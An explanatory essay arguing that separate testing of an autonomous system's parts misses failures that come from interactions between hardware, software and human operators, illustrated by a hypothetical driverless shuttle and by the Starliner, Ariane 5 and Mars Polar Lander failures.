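# Why testing the parts of an autonomous system separately is not enough: physical-software coupling and human operators

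## What it means to test an autonomous system part by part

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for some period without continuous human control. Driverless cars, delivery drones and planetary landers are examples. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers and consulted thirteen practitioners and researchers for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, and found no universal definition of the term. Some interviewees thought a system had to keep learning to count as autonomous, while others accepted systems that follow fixed rules. Many of those consulted would also have included pure software.

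Cars, drones and spacecraft are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process and that process determines what the software receives. Unlike a payroll program, a program that steers a car affects its own next input, because turning the wheels changes where the camera points.

Engineers usually test an autonomous system in parts, and often they have little choice. They go wrong when they draw conclusions about the whole system from how each part behaved on its own.

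### One vehicle, from camera to brake

Suppose a small driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a street where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. Its sensor, a camera, records an image. Perception software turns the image into a list of objects, in this case one pedestrian, 30 metres ahead and a metre from the lane. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds and how likely the pedestrian is to step out. Planning software picks a path and a lower speed. Control software converts that speed into a command for a specific brake pressure. The brake is the actuator, the device that moves the machinery, and it presses pads against discs.

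As the shuttle slows, its nose dips and the camera tilts a little towards the road, so the next image comes from a new place and angle. The whole sequence then runs again, many times a second.

The shuttle also has an operator, a person who supervises, advises or can take over an autonomous system, either on board or remotely. This operator works in an office across town. When a parked van blocks the lane, the shuttle stops and sends her a request, and she looks at the video and approves a way around it. She is part of the loop, just as the brake is, because she sees the street through the same camera that feeds perception, and her answer goes into the planning software.

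Engineers divide a system into parts in whatever way suits them, so other divisions are possible. Song and colleagues cite one by the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, into perception, reflection, planning, goal management and self-adaptation. Every division requires interface assumptions, which are assumptions built into a part or its test about what the other parts will send it or do. The shuttle's planning software, for instance, works only if the brakes can slow the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared, but the people who write that software do not usually measure the brakes.

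A coupling is a path by which the state of one part changes the behaviour of another, intended or not. The wire from the control computer to the brake is an intended coupling. Braking also dips the vehicle's nose, which changes what the camera records. This is a coupling too, but a diagram of the software would not show it.

### Kinds of test, and three ways to cut

A unit test checks one part alone. For example, engineers might run the perception software on a thousand stored photographs and count the pedestrians it misses. An integration test joins two or more parts, such as perception and planning, and checks that they work together. A whole-system test runs the assembled software and hardware, with the operator if there is one, under conditions like those of actual use.

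When a test leaves out part of the system, a stand-in has to replace whatever is missing. It might be a program that imitates the brake, a simulated street, data from an earlier drive, or an operator who reads from a script. Sometimes the stand-in replaces only the surroundings, as in hardware-in-the-loop testing, where the real computer interacts with a simulated world.

Tests also differ in whether the software's output affects its next input. Suppose engineers play back a recording of a human driver who braked for the pedestrian, and the software under test chooses not to brake. In an open-loop test, they mark the choice as wrong, but the next frame still shows the vehicle slowing because the human braked. In a closed-loop test, the software's choice affects what happens next, so the simulated shuttle keeps its speed and the pedestrian gets closer. Only the closed-loop test can show what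 follows from the software's own mistake. However, a closed-loop test run entirely in simulation still tests only the software.

Segregated testing means testing a system's parts separately and inferring from the results how the whole will behave. A team relies on it when it declares a shuttle fit for the street because each part passed its own tests. Testing the planning software alone to catch bugs is ordinary engineering, as long as the team doesn't treat the results as evidence of how the whole shuttle will behave.

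Engineers most commonly divide the tests by module, with separate tests for perception and planning. They can also divide them by mission phase. A spacecraft team may test cruise and landing in separate campaigns, and the shuttle's makers may separately test leaving the depot, driving in traffic and letting passengers off. Each campaign then begins from a state the testers chose, but in service a phase begins from the state the previous one left, which may include hot brakes, a half-empty battery or a value in memory that the software never reset.

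Testing by layer separates software, hardware and people. Programs run on office computers, brakes are tested on a bench, and operators learn their job in a classroom. Testers can combine this division freely with others. For example, a test that runs perception software on an office computer, using only images from street driving, isolates one function, one layer and one driving environment.

### Why engineers test this way

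The first reason to test parts separately is that road testing is expensive. The people Song and colleagues interviewed thought that driving some number of millions of kilometres would establish a vehicle's safety statistically, a view also found in several of the papers the team reviewed. The interviewees also thought that driving that far within a few years would cost too much and might still miss rare failures. After each software change, engineers must also reconsider how much the earlier driving still proves. By contrast, a computer can run a test on a thousand photographs in very little time, and the team can repeat it after every change.

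Engineers can also repeat a test with the same photographs, but they can't repeat a drive down a street exactly. Song and colleagues report that engineers find it hard to track, record and reproduce failures, especially fatal crashes and near-crashes. Testing parts separately is also safer for the testers and everyone near them. A brake can burst on a bench behind a screen without injuring anyone, and a responsible engineer would not test an unproven pedestrian detector on real pedestrians.

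Separate tests also help find which part is at fault. If the assembled shuttle brakes too late, the cause may be the camera, any of four programs, the brake, or what the operator approved. If the brake fails a test on its own, there are far fewer possible causes to check.

Suppose a system has ten parts, and each part has ten conditions that matter to it, such as ten levels of light for the camera and ten temperatures for the brake. Testing the parts separately takes 10 × 10 = 100 tests. Testing every combination of conditions takes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, tests, which would last about 317 years at one test a second. This total does not account for the order in which conditions follow one another.

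This calculation rules out testing every combination, but it does not rule out testing the whole system. Suppose a fault appears only when two particular conditions in two different parts coincide. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations, which gives 4,500 combinations to try. One run of the whole system tries 45 of them at once, and a standard construction in combinatorics gives a set of 121 runs that covers all 4,500, while the hundred separate tests cover none. Faults that need three or more conditions to coincide require many more runs, and the number of runs then starts to limit what can be tested.

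The difficulty of testing depends on the system. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research body that advises the US military, some autonomous functions pose no new difficulty for testers because they apply simple thresholds or combine readings from a few sensors. Traditional testing works for these functions because few quantities can vary independently, so their state space, the set of all situations the system can be in, has few dimensions. A device that brakes whenever a radar reading falls below a fixed distance is close to this simple case, but the shuttle is not, because it relies on camera images and guesses about pedestrians.

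### From tested parts to a safe whole

A manufacturer that has test results for a vehicle's parts needs four premises to draw a conclusion about the whole vehicle.

- (A) Each part meets its specification on the inputs tested.
- (B) Those inputs cover what the part will receive in the assembled system.
- (C) If every part meets its specification, the whole is safe.
- (D) Operators act as the tests assume, however the machine behaves.

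Therefore the assembled system is safe.

Critics of segregated testing agree that brakes that fail on the bench should not go on the road. They dispute whether such tests are sufficient. If A and B hold, every part will meet its specification in service. C extends that result to the whole system, and D rules out people disrupting it. This logic is mostly sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Separate tests directly establish only A. Support for the other three has to come from analysis of the design, experience with similar machines, or tests of another kind.

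In Premise B, "cover" has to mean that the untried inputs would have given no worse results, since testers cannot try every input. To know that, testers must know what inputs the other parts and the world will send. Song and colleagues mention a man who made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling a child's cart holding 99 mobile phones. The phones were presumably working as they should. The software evidently treated many slow phones on a road as many slow vehicles, an interface assumption that had worked well until then.

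Machines that learn in service weaken B further, and A with it. Song and colleagues note that the same input can lead to different results once a system has adapted after deployment, so a test result from March may be a poor guide to the machine's behaviour in June. They conclude that unit testing, component testing and code review are inadequate for systems that rely on AI. Their evidence is a literature review and a small sample of people, recruited largely from a regional network of testers and from their own contacts. It indicates what practitioners worry about but does not measure how often separately tested systems fail. Their main reason also concerns learned behaviour, which depends on data as well as code, so it does not address C, which can fail even in a machine with no learned behaviour.

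The shuttle can fail to stop in time even when every part meets its specification. Suppose it must stop within 20 metres when a pedestrian steps out while it is travelling at 10 metres per second. The specification allows perception 0.5 seconds to report the pedestrian, prediction and planning a combined 0.3 seconds, and control and brake 0.2 seconds to reach full pressure, after which the brakes must slow the vehicle at 3 metres per second squared. If each part just meets its specification, the delays add up to one second, in which the shuttle covers 10 metres. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7 metres. The shuttle therefore stops after about 26.7 metres, nearly 7 metres beyond the limit.

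This is an interaction failure, a harmful outcom​e that arises even though every part met its specification. It is easy to prevent, because anyone who adds up the delays can predict it. The strongest defence of separate testing starts from cases like this one. It holds that if engineers write each part's guarantees and assumptions precisely enough, as a contract, they can prove C. Couplings that nobody thought to write down, such as the dip of the nose, are harder for this defence to handle.

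C is also wrong in a more statistical form. If ten parts each work 99.9 per cent of the time, multiplication gives 99.0 per cent for all ten working together. This calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently, and the result measures safety only if harm comes solely from parts that fail. The late stop is a counterexample to the second condition. Independence is no safer an assumption across a fleet. IDA warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to share the same failure modes, possibly at the same moment.

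Premise D differs from the others because an operator has no specification in the way a brake does. In a test, a scripted operator correctly approves the route around the van within five seconds. The premise is demanding because it must hold "however the machine behaves". The real operator might well match the script on her first day, but look less closely after several hundred routine requests. Song and colleagues list as an open question whether test scenarios reflect how human operators actually react. IDA adds that machines may in some circumstances decide too fast, or too far away, for adequate human oversight, in which case even an attentive operator cannot do what the scripted operator does.

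Removing human operators does not solve the problem, because it also removes a safeguard that was never on the list of parts. A bus driver who smells burning pulls over, even if no specification tells her to. IDA observes that human training and common sense have traditionally prevented certain failures, and that testers will now have to check for those failures explicitly.

Defence testers have worked on these difficulties for more than a decade. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the office for developmental testing, which is testing while a system is still taking shape, sponsored a workshop in 2015 to identify the challenges and others in 2019 and 2022 to gather lessons learned and best practices. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) set procedures for operational testing, which tries a system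 under realistic conditions of use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September 2025, after missing a publication date planned for 2024. The office meant the guidebook to address the removal of human operators and to explain specific challenges, including data, safety, human-machine teaming, and "design for test", which means building a system from the start so that testers can examine it.

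## When a test replaces part of the system with a stand-in

Whether the test inputs cover those in service (premise B) depends heavily on the stand-ins that supply the test inputs. Whoever builds a stand-in has to decide how the missing part behaves, and that decision becomes an interface assumption of the test.

The shuttle's planning software assumes braking of 3 metres per second squared. Suppose engineers test it against an emulator, a program that imitates the brake, and the emulator's author took the same figure from the same specification. From 10 metres per second, the emulated shuttle stops in 16.7 metres, as the planning software predicts, and the test passes. If the real brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared on a wet road, the real shuttle needs 25 metres. Repeating the test would not reveal the extra 8.3 metres, because the software and the emulator contain the same mistake.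 Had the author measured a wet brake instead, the emulated shuttle would have travelled farther than predicted and the test would have failed.

### The clock on Boeing's Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital flight, which had no crew, launched on 20 December 2019 on a United Launch Alliance (ULA) Atlas V rocket. The rocket released the capsule on a path that fell just short of orbit. Starliner was then supposed to fire its engines 31 minutes into the flight to enter orbit, a maneuver called the orbital insertion burn (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*).

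The timing of the burn depended on the mission elapsed timer, a clock that should start from zero at lift-off. Starliner set this clock by reading the time from the rocket's computer. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct time only in the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown, and Starliner read it before that phase began. The capsule's clock was therefore about 11 hours ahead. Kathy Lueders, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, attributed the fault to how a software requirement was implemented (We Report Space, *Boeing to Review 1 Million Lines of Starliner Code After Second OFT*, 2020).

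Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2021), who were flight directors for Starliner, describe what happened next in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*. Three sequencers, programs that issue commands when certain conditions occur, ran the capsule's automation. After separation from the rocket, one sequencer set the burn for the planned time. By the capsule's clock, that time and the time for turning the capsule to point its engines the right way had both passed more than ten hours earlier. Each sequencer worked as expected, but on wrong input. Designers had put cross-checks between sequencers elsewhere in the software, but not at this point.

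Ground controllers commanded a burn by hand and put the capsule into a stable orbit, but it used too much propellant to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

Boeing and ULA had tested the launch together using real equipment. Boeing loaded Starliner's flight software onto the capsule's electronic units and sent them to ULA in Denver, according to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*. The simulation ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, later said that running it "a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the error, according to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*.

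If he is right, the capsule's computers already had the wrong time during the Denver test. Nobody noticed because the test stopped before the insertion burn, which Dempsey and colleagues note was the only event in the mission that used the clock directly.

Boeing tested the rest of the mission in separate pieces, each of which had to start from some clock setting. In a test of the burn alone, that setting stands in for the one the launch phase would have passed on. If the tester sets the clock correctly, the burn happens on schedule, because the sequencers work. The error is in the handover from launch to burn, which is not included in the test of either phase.

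Mulholland said the team thought it more logical to test the mission in chunks because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours of computer time. That is a fair reason not to simulate the whole journey to the station, but it does not explain why the joint test stopped at separation, only minutes before the burn was due. He gave reporters a better explanation when he said the team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to this clock, so they saw no reason to keep the test running.

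### The missing thruster map

After the missed burn, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the software for similar errors and found one late on 21 December, while Starliner was still in orbit.

To return to Earth, Starliner fires its engines to leave orbit and then splits into two modules. The crew module has the heat shield and lands. The service module, which carries the propulsion system, must fire its own thrusters to get clear of the crew module before it burns up in the atmosphere. To command the thrusters, the software needs a jet map, which identifies the thrusters and their valves. Starliner needed one map for when the modules are joined and computers in the crew module command the thrusters, and another for after separation, when a propulsion controller on the service module takes over.

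Boeing had adapted this controller from another programme. SpaceNews reported from a Boeing briefing that the requirement for a second map was missing from the controller's interface control documents, which specify how it connects to the rest of the spacecraft. The software therefore used the same map for both situations, and the service module might have run back into the capsule. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, warned of a possible "catastrophic spacecraft failure", according to The Space Review's *Starliner software setback*. Boeing said the outcome was unclear, but its officials accepted that a collision could have damaged the heat shield.

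Engineers had run a qualification test, the formal check before flight, on this part of the software. The real controller was in New Mexico, where another team needed it to test-fire the service module's thrusters, so the laboratory used an emulator. Spaceflight Now quotes Mulholland as saying that the emulator did not have the correct map either. This is the same problem as with the wet brake. If the engineers who built the emulator worked from the same interface documents as everyone else, they had no way to know that a second map existed, and the test could confirm only that the software and the emulator, both based on those documents, agreed with each other.

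By the time of the flight the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers re-ran the separation sequence with it, found the fault and sent corrected software to the capsule about three hours before landing. Using the real hardware helped, but Jim Chilton, who led Boeing's space and launch business, doubted that anyone would have found the error if the problem with the clock had not already prompted engineers to look.

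### Boeing's defence and the five-day rehearsal

Mulholland insisted that his team had not taken shortcuts. He said it had done "an abundance of testing", with gaps in certain areas. According to Aerospace America, he also told reporters that Boeing was not alone in testing a mission in chunks. The published findings do not contradict his account of the team's motives.

A joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations. Of these, Burghardt counts 21 on testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. According to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*, the reviewers wanted this test to use as much flight hardware as possible, and NASA wanted emulators close enough to the real system to reveal problems. Boeing also decided that its future test plans would specify exactly which hardware must be in the laboratory.

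The first full rehearsal took place in April 2021 and lasted five days. SciTechDaily's *Boeing's Starliner Completes Full Space Station Mission Simulation* (2021), which reprints NASA's account, describes a run that began 26 hours before launch and continued through docking, undocking, landing and power-down. The early start matters because the clock fault began about 11 hours before launch, and a simulation that started near lift-off with a correct clock would have missed it. Controllers in Houston commanded the simulated capsule using their actual flight procedures, two astronauts watched from crew displays in Boeing's laboratory, and ULA also took part. NASA reports that before a later crewed flight, astronauts went through the mission in a flight deck simulator with the software they would use in space.

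The 2021 rehearsal needed months of preparation and weeks of dry runs, which helps explain why a team would rather test in chunks. It joined the mission's phases but still relied on stand-ins. Engineers fed the computers simulated sensor data, and a laboratory in Houston cannot reproduce the heat of a thruster firing in space. The rehearsal was therefore poorly suited to catching thruster failures like those on Starliner's crewed flight in 2024.

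Dempsey and colleagues explain why better emulators are hard to build. Engineers can imitate the software in a power controller fairly easily. But the software in a device that measures the spacecraft's motion may be almost as complex as the flight computer's, so simulator developers simplify it. A device of this kind destroyed a European rocket in 1996, after system tests that had used a simulated substitute for it.

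### Ariane 5: a proven part in a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one as a backup. Their design, including the software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

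Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, the designers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the countdown could restart after a late hold without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

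The failure then unfolded in a fraction of a second:

1. The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew much larger than it ever had before.
2. The software tried to convert the value into a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The conversion failed.
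3. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke up the rocket.

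Engineers identified seven variables whose conversion could cause this error and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer's workload was limited and they believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The loss therefore comes close to a pure interaction failure, because the supplier followed the specification, including the instruction to shut down, but the specification was wrong for the rocket.

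The test programme had two chances to find this out, but no test ran the real inertial unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, and for environmental conditions went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but did not test it on Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Elsewhere, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, including the planned Ariane 5 trajectory, with many real pieces of equipment connected, but software modules replaced both inertial units. In this system-level testing, they used the real unit only in some open-loop tests, apparently to check electrical connections and basic communication.

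The original plan put the real units into the full simulations and fed them artificial sensor signals, but the project dropped this plan in 1992 for four reasons. The units were supposed to be fully qualified already by their own tests. The electronics that generated the artificial signals were not precise enough to test the navigation software. Only a model could simulate certain failures. The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would have made them harder to connect.

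Lions accepted all four reasons for leaving the unit out of the system test as technically valid but still thought the decision carried a definite risk. The first reason, that the unit test had already covered the unit, is the weak one because that test had not covered the new trajectory. The board's rule was that a simulator may replace a part only after a careful check that earlier tests covered that part completely, and nobody made that check successfully here.

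The board also identified a test that would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have fed the real unit simulated accelerometer signals based on Ariane 5's predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board was slightly more cautious about the full simulations, concluding that including the units could have revealed the problem. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer using the actual flight trajectory, and the same chain of events followed.

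### Why one remedy does not fix all three

The three faults call for different tests, and the remedy for one would have done little for the others.

Testing did not reveal the error in Starliner's thruster map because the emulator standing in for the real controller was wrong. A longer simulation with the same emulator would not have revealed it either. Engineers needed to test with either the real controller or an emulator based directly on it.

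The Denver test missed the clock error because it ended too early. More realistic equipment would not have helped, since the test already used the capsule's own avionics and flight software. The amount of real hardware in a test is therefore a poor measure of how much the test can reveal.

For Ariane 5, engineers took an input range from Ariane 4. They could have run the real unit for a full 40 seconds on signals from an Ariane 4 flight and seen nothing wrong. Years of successful Ariane 4 launches had in effect tested the hardware this way without revealing the problem, because the value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory.

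Each of the three faults involves an assumption about an interface: that the rocket's time is correct whenever the capsule reads it, that one map serves for the whole mission, or that horizontal speed stays low for the first 40 seconds. Lueders similarly told reporters in July 2020, after NASA's second review of the Starliner flight, "Where we had problems was across interfaces," according to SpaceNews.

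### Whether the tests were merely careless

An engineer who tests parts separately may object that these tests were done badly, which doesn't discredit the method. The Starliner case offers much evidence for this objection. Doug Loverro, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, spoke of "numerous process escapes" in the design, development and testing of the software, according to SpaceNews. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* reports that he also conceded that NASA's own oversight had been insufficient. A good code review could have caught the missing condition on the clock without any simulation.

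Boeing's later audit of about a million lines of code also supports the method. By the end of February 2020, the company had checked all the software with complex or moderately complex logic and most of the rest. It had found a few gaps in testing but no further software errors, SpaceNews reported. Boeing was auditing its own work, but if the result is right, testing in pieces had left very few errors. The two flights became famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often stand-ins mislead testers.

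Carelessness explains the Ariane failure less well. Lions praised the quality of the programme's engineering and documentation, and noted that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems. Several partners had examined the risky conversions and agreed which to protect, but they did not record their reasons in the source code, and the volume of documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. Equally diligent reviewers with the same documents might well have missed it too.

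Past success makes such assumptions harder to see. In 2020, Steve Stich, then manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, admitted to reporters that the agency had watched Boeing's software less closely than that of SpaceX, its other supplier of crew capsules, partly because Boeing's methods were familiar. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* later found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing, in part because Starliner used components that had flown before. The Ariane project had likewise thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. But a component's record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

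The objection is right about each fault individually. Separate testing could even have saved Ariane 5, since the turntable test would have exercised one unit on its own. But identifying the test that mattered takes hindsight. Before a flight, testers must decide what they can safely leave out and when to stop, and they base those decisions on the same understanding of the system that the tests are supposed to check. Boeing's team stopped at separation because it thought the clock was unimportant. More care would have reduced the number of such mistakes, but even a carefully run test cannot reveal a false assumption that its designers built into it.

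To find such assumptions before a flight, Lions recommended that engineers list every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives and compare the list with the known limits of the equipment. This works for assumptions people can recognise once they look. For the rest, the European Space Agency adopted a cruder precaution, announced in *Ariane 501* (1996). The agency would use real equipment wherever possible and deliberately overlap successive tests of the equipment, the rocket stages and the whole system, even if that meant testing some things twice.

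## How hardware and software affect each other in ways separate tests miss

The assembled system could be unsafe even if every part passed its tests and every stand-in were perfect, giving each part exactly what it would receive in service. Premise C, that the whole is safe if every part meets its specification, needs its own support, and it fails whenever parts that behave as specified cause harm together. These interaction failures occur through couplings between parts. Engineers design some couplings, but others exist only because the parts share a metal frame, a battery or a processor.

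### Three acceptable delays

A small calculation is enough to break premise C. Suppose the shuttle has drifted a distance x from the middle of its lane, and the steering software moves it back at a speed proportional to x. If the software always had the current value of x, the error would shrink smoothly to zero. But the camera takes time to report the position, the computer takes time to work out a command, and the steering motor takes time to respond. The shuttle therefore reacts to where it was d seconds ago, and its error changes at the rate

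dx/dt = −K x(t − d)

Here x(t − d) is the error d seconds before time t, and K sets how strongly the software corrects. With K = 4 per second, an error of 10 centimetres makes the shuttle move sideways at 40 centimetres per second.

A short delay does little harm, but with a longer one, the software keeps steering the shuttle away from the side it started on after it has crossed the middle of the lane. The shuttle overshoots, and the next correction overshoots the other way. At the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow, their size stays constant, so x = cos(ωt), where ω measures how fast the shuttle swings. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt), and the right side is −K cos(ωt − ωd). The shortest delay at which the two sides agree is a quarter of a cycle, ωd = π/2, which makes ω equal to K. The swings therefore die out when K × d is below π/2, or about 1.57,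 and grow when it is above.

Suppose the specification allows the sensor, the computer and the actuator 0.15 seconds each, and each takes exactly that long. The engineers test each part alone, then every pair, replacing the missing parts with stand-ins that respond instantly.

| Real parts in the test | Total delay d | K × d | What the error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.15 s | 0.6 | Almost vanishes within one cycle |
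| Any two | 0.30 s | 1.2 | Shrinks by more than half each cycle |
| All three | 0.45 s | 1.8 | Grows by about 45 per cent each cycle |

Every part passes its tests, and so does every pair of parts, but the assembled shuttle is unstable. Its swings grow from 10 centimetres to nearly 90 centimetres in ten seconds, with each cycle taking about 1.7 seconds. Testing in pairs misses this because each test leaves out one of the three delays. The 121 runs described earlier, which covered every pair of conditions, would be more likely to catch it because each used the whole system.

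As with the shuttle that stopped too late, a competent engineer who knows the formula can prevent this failure, either by dividing the allowable delay of just under 0.39 seconds among the parts or by choosing a lower K. The calculation gets harder when a delay varies. Suppose the real sensor and actuator take 0.13 seconds each and the computer takes 0.12, so that K × d is 1.52 and the assembled shuttle passes its test on a quiet street. On a crowded street the computer has more people to track and needs 0.15 seconds, which is still within its specification. K × d rises to 1.64, and the shuttle begins to weave.

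A similar concern arose after NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) discusses the simplified models that engineers had used to check the lander's steering during its final descent. The board thought these simplifications might together have used up the margin that kept the lander under control, although none of them concerned it individually.

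### Heat, vibration and other physical paths

The board considered 33 ways the mission might have failed. Its findings include examples of most of the physical paths that a software diagram leaves out. Except for the last, the examples below are weaknesses that the board found but did not consider the likely cause of the loss.

Heat can travel between parts through whatever holds them together. On the lander, a support that may have been as cold as −20 °C touched a propellant tank near its outlet, where there was no heater or insulation. A sensor on a nearby fuel line read 4.6 °C, only 3 degrees above the fuel's freezing point. Slush in one outlet would have made the two tanks drain unevenly and shifted the lander's centre of mass, so the steering software would have had to control an unbalanced vehicle. The propulsion and thermal engineers had not communicated well, and the thermal model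 contained an error.

The project avoided the expense of developing a throttle valve for the descent engines by having the software pulse twelve engines on and off. Each pulse sent pressure waves back through the fuel lines, the same effect that makes household pipes bang when someone shuts a tap quickly. These waves can damage valves and make the surrounding structure vibrate. The board accepted the tests of this effect on the thrusters, but it still advised the next lander's builders to fire at least three live engines together on realistic plumbing.

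Controllers had postponed changing the lander's default radio settings until after landing because they did not want to risk sending the command in flight. According to JPL, a voltage drop before that change would have left the lander unable to use its link with a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Separate tests of the battery and the radio would not reveal this problem, since a radio on a bench normally gets steady power.

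Radio waves can also disturb equipment that has nothing to do with communication. The lander carried small explosive charges to release its parts during descent, and engineers feared that its main transmitter might set one off. They therefore never switched on the transmitter's amplifier during the voyage, which meant they could not check it in place.

Programs that share a processor affect each other's timing, as in the crowded street example. Sudden jumps in the processor's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the lander's designers took care to keep it constant, which later had major consequences.

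Finally, motion can disturb a sensor, as when the shuttle's nose dips and disturbs its camera. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because the jolt of its legs unfolding set off its touchdown sensors, and the software then shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still descending.

A good bench test removes most of these disturbances so engineers can repeat the test and compare results. It gives the part clean power and a steady mount at room temperature. Spacecraft builders put some disturbances back with shaking tables and vacuum chambers, but they have to choose how much heat or shaking to apply, and they can choose the wrong amount if they don't know what the neighbouring parts will produce.

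The board's review of the test programme fits this account fairly well. It rated the checks on 44 functions between launch and landing and found 14 inadequate. It accepted the work on the parachute, the descent engines and the unfolding of the legs, but rejected the work on control stability, propulsion temperatures, the radar's response to sloping ground and touchdown sensing. Those last four all depend on how parts affect one another or respond to their surroundings. Engineers had also tested the radio link to the orbiter piecemeal, and the board still rated that work adequate because all the pieces seemed to be accounted for, although it recommended end-to-end tests in future.

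### Mars Polar Lander's legs

On 3 December 1999, Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere. This pointed its antenna away from Earth, as planned, and nobody heard from it again.

The lander was supposed to descend on a parachute, unfold its three legs, drop free and slow itself with its engines. The engines had to stop as soon as it touched the ground. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. The software recorded a landing if a sensor gave two "touchdown" readings in a row, so a single stray reading had no effect.

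The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the jolt produced false signals in the sensors. In tests these lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. Two readings in a row from any one leg were enough for the software to register a touchdown. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those limits the result depended on the timing of the readings, so a signal of 12 milliseconds would produce two about one time in five.

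The jolt soon passed and the sensors went back to normal, but the software kept the stored result. About a minute later the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the height at which the software was allowed to act on a touchdown. It first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that still indicated touchdown. None did, so it accepted them all as healthy, used the result stored a minute earlier and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the intended 2.4.

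The system's designers had written a requirement that should have prevented this, which barred the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. But they did not give false signals as the reason, and whoever copied the requirements into the software specification left this one out. The specification kept another requirement, to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere so that the processor's workload would stay constant. As a result, the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded, and the precaution about workload exposed the lander to false touchdown signals.

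Engineers came close to finding the fault several times. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 recorded the false signals, but nobody recognised their importance. Two weeks later, programmers reviewed the touchdown code line by line in a meeting that the sensor engineer did not attend. Another test simulated a sensor stuck on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave the team some confidence, but nobody tested a signal that came and went.

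The best opportunity to catch the fault came on 4 June 1998, when the team unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown software running. The software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because the sensors had been miswired after an error in a drawing. Once the technicians had fixed the wiring, they pushed on the footpads again and the software detected a touchdown, but they did not unfold the legs again. JPL concluded that a second unfolding "might have detected" the fault. Thomas Young, who chaired a second review, told reporters that the system test should have identified the false signals, according to Spaceflight Now.

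This was a whole-system test in the way that mattered, since it joined the real legs and sensors with the flight software. It missed the fault because of a wiring error and because the team then accepted a simpler test as a replacement. Pushing on a footpad shows that a sensor can detect the ground, but it doesn't reproduce the jolt of an unfolding leg.

After the loss, an engineer found the fault by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed a touchdown-simulation button too early, released it when he noticed his mistake, and was surprised when the engines later shut down too soon. That lander's builders corrected the logic by adding one line of code that reset the stored result.

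A premature shutdown is therefore the probable cause, but it is not proven. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent, so no flight data confirm what happened. The evidence comes from ground tests in which engineers unfolded the next lander's legs twice at Martian temperatures. Both times, the false signals would have shut down the engines. The board had little doubt about its finding, but it listed six other plausible causes, including a landing on ground too steep or rough to survive. The finding also holds only if the lander was still working when its final descent began.

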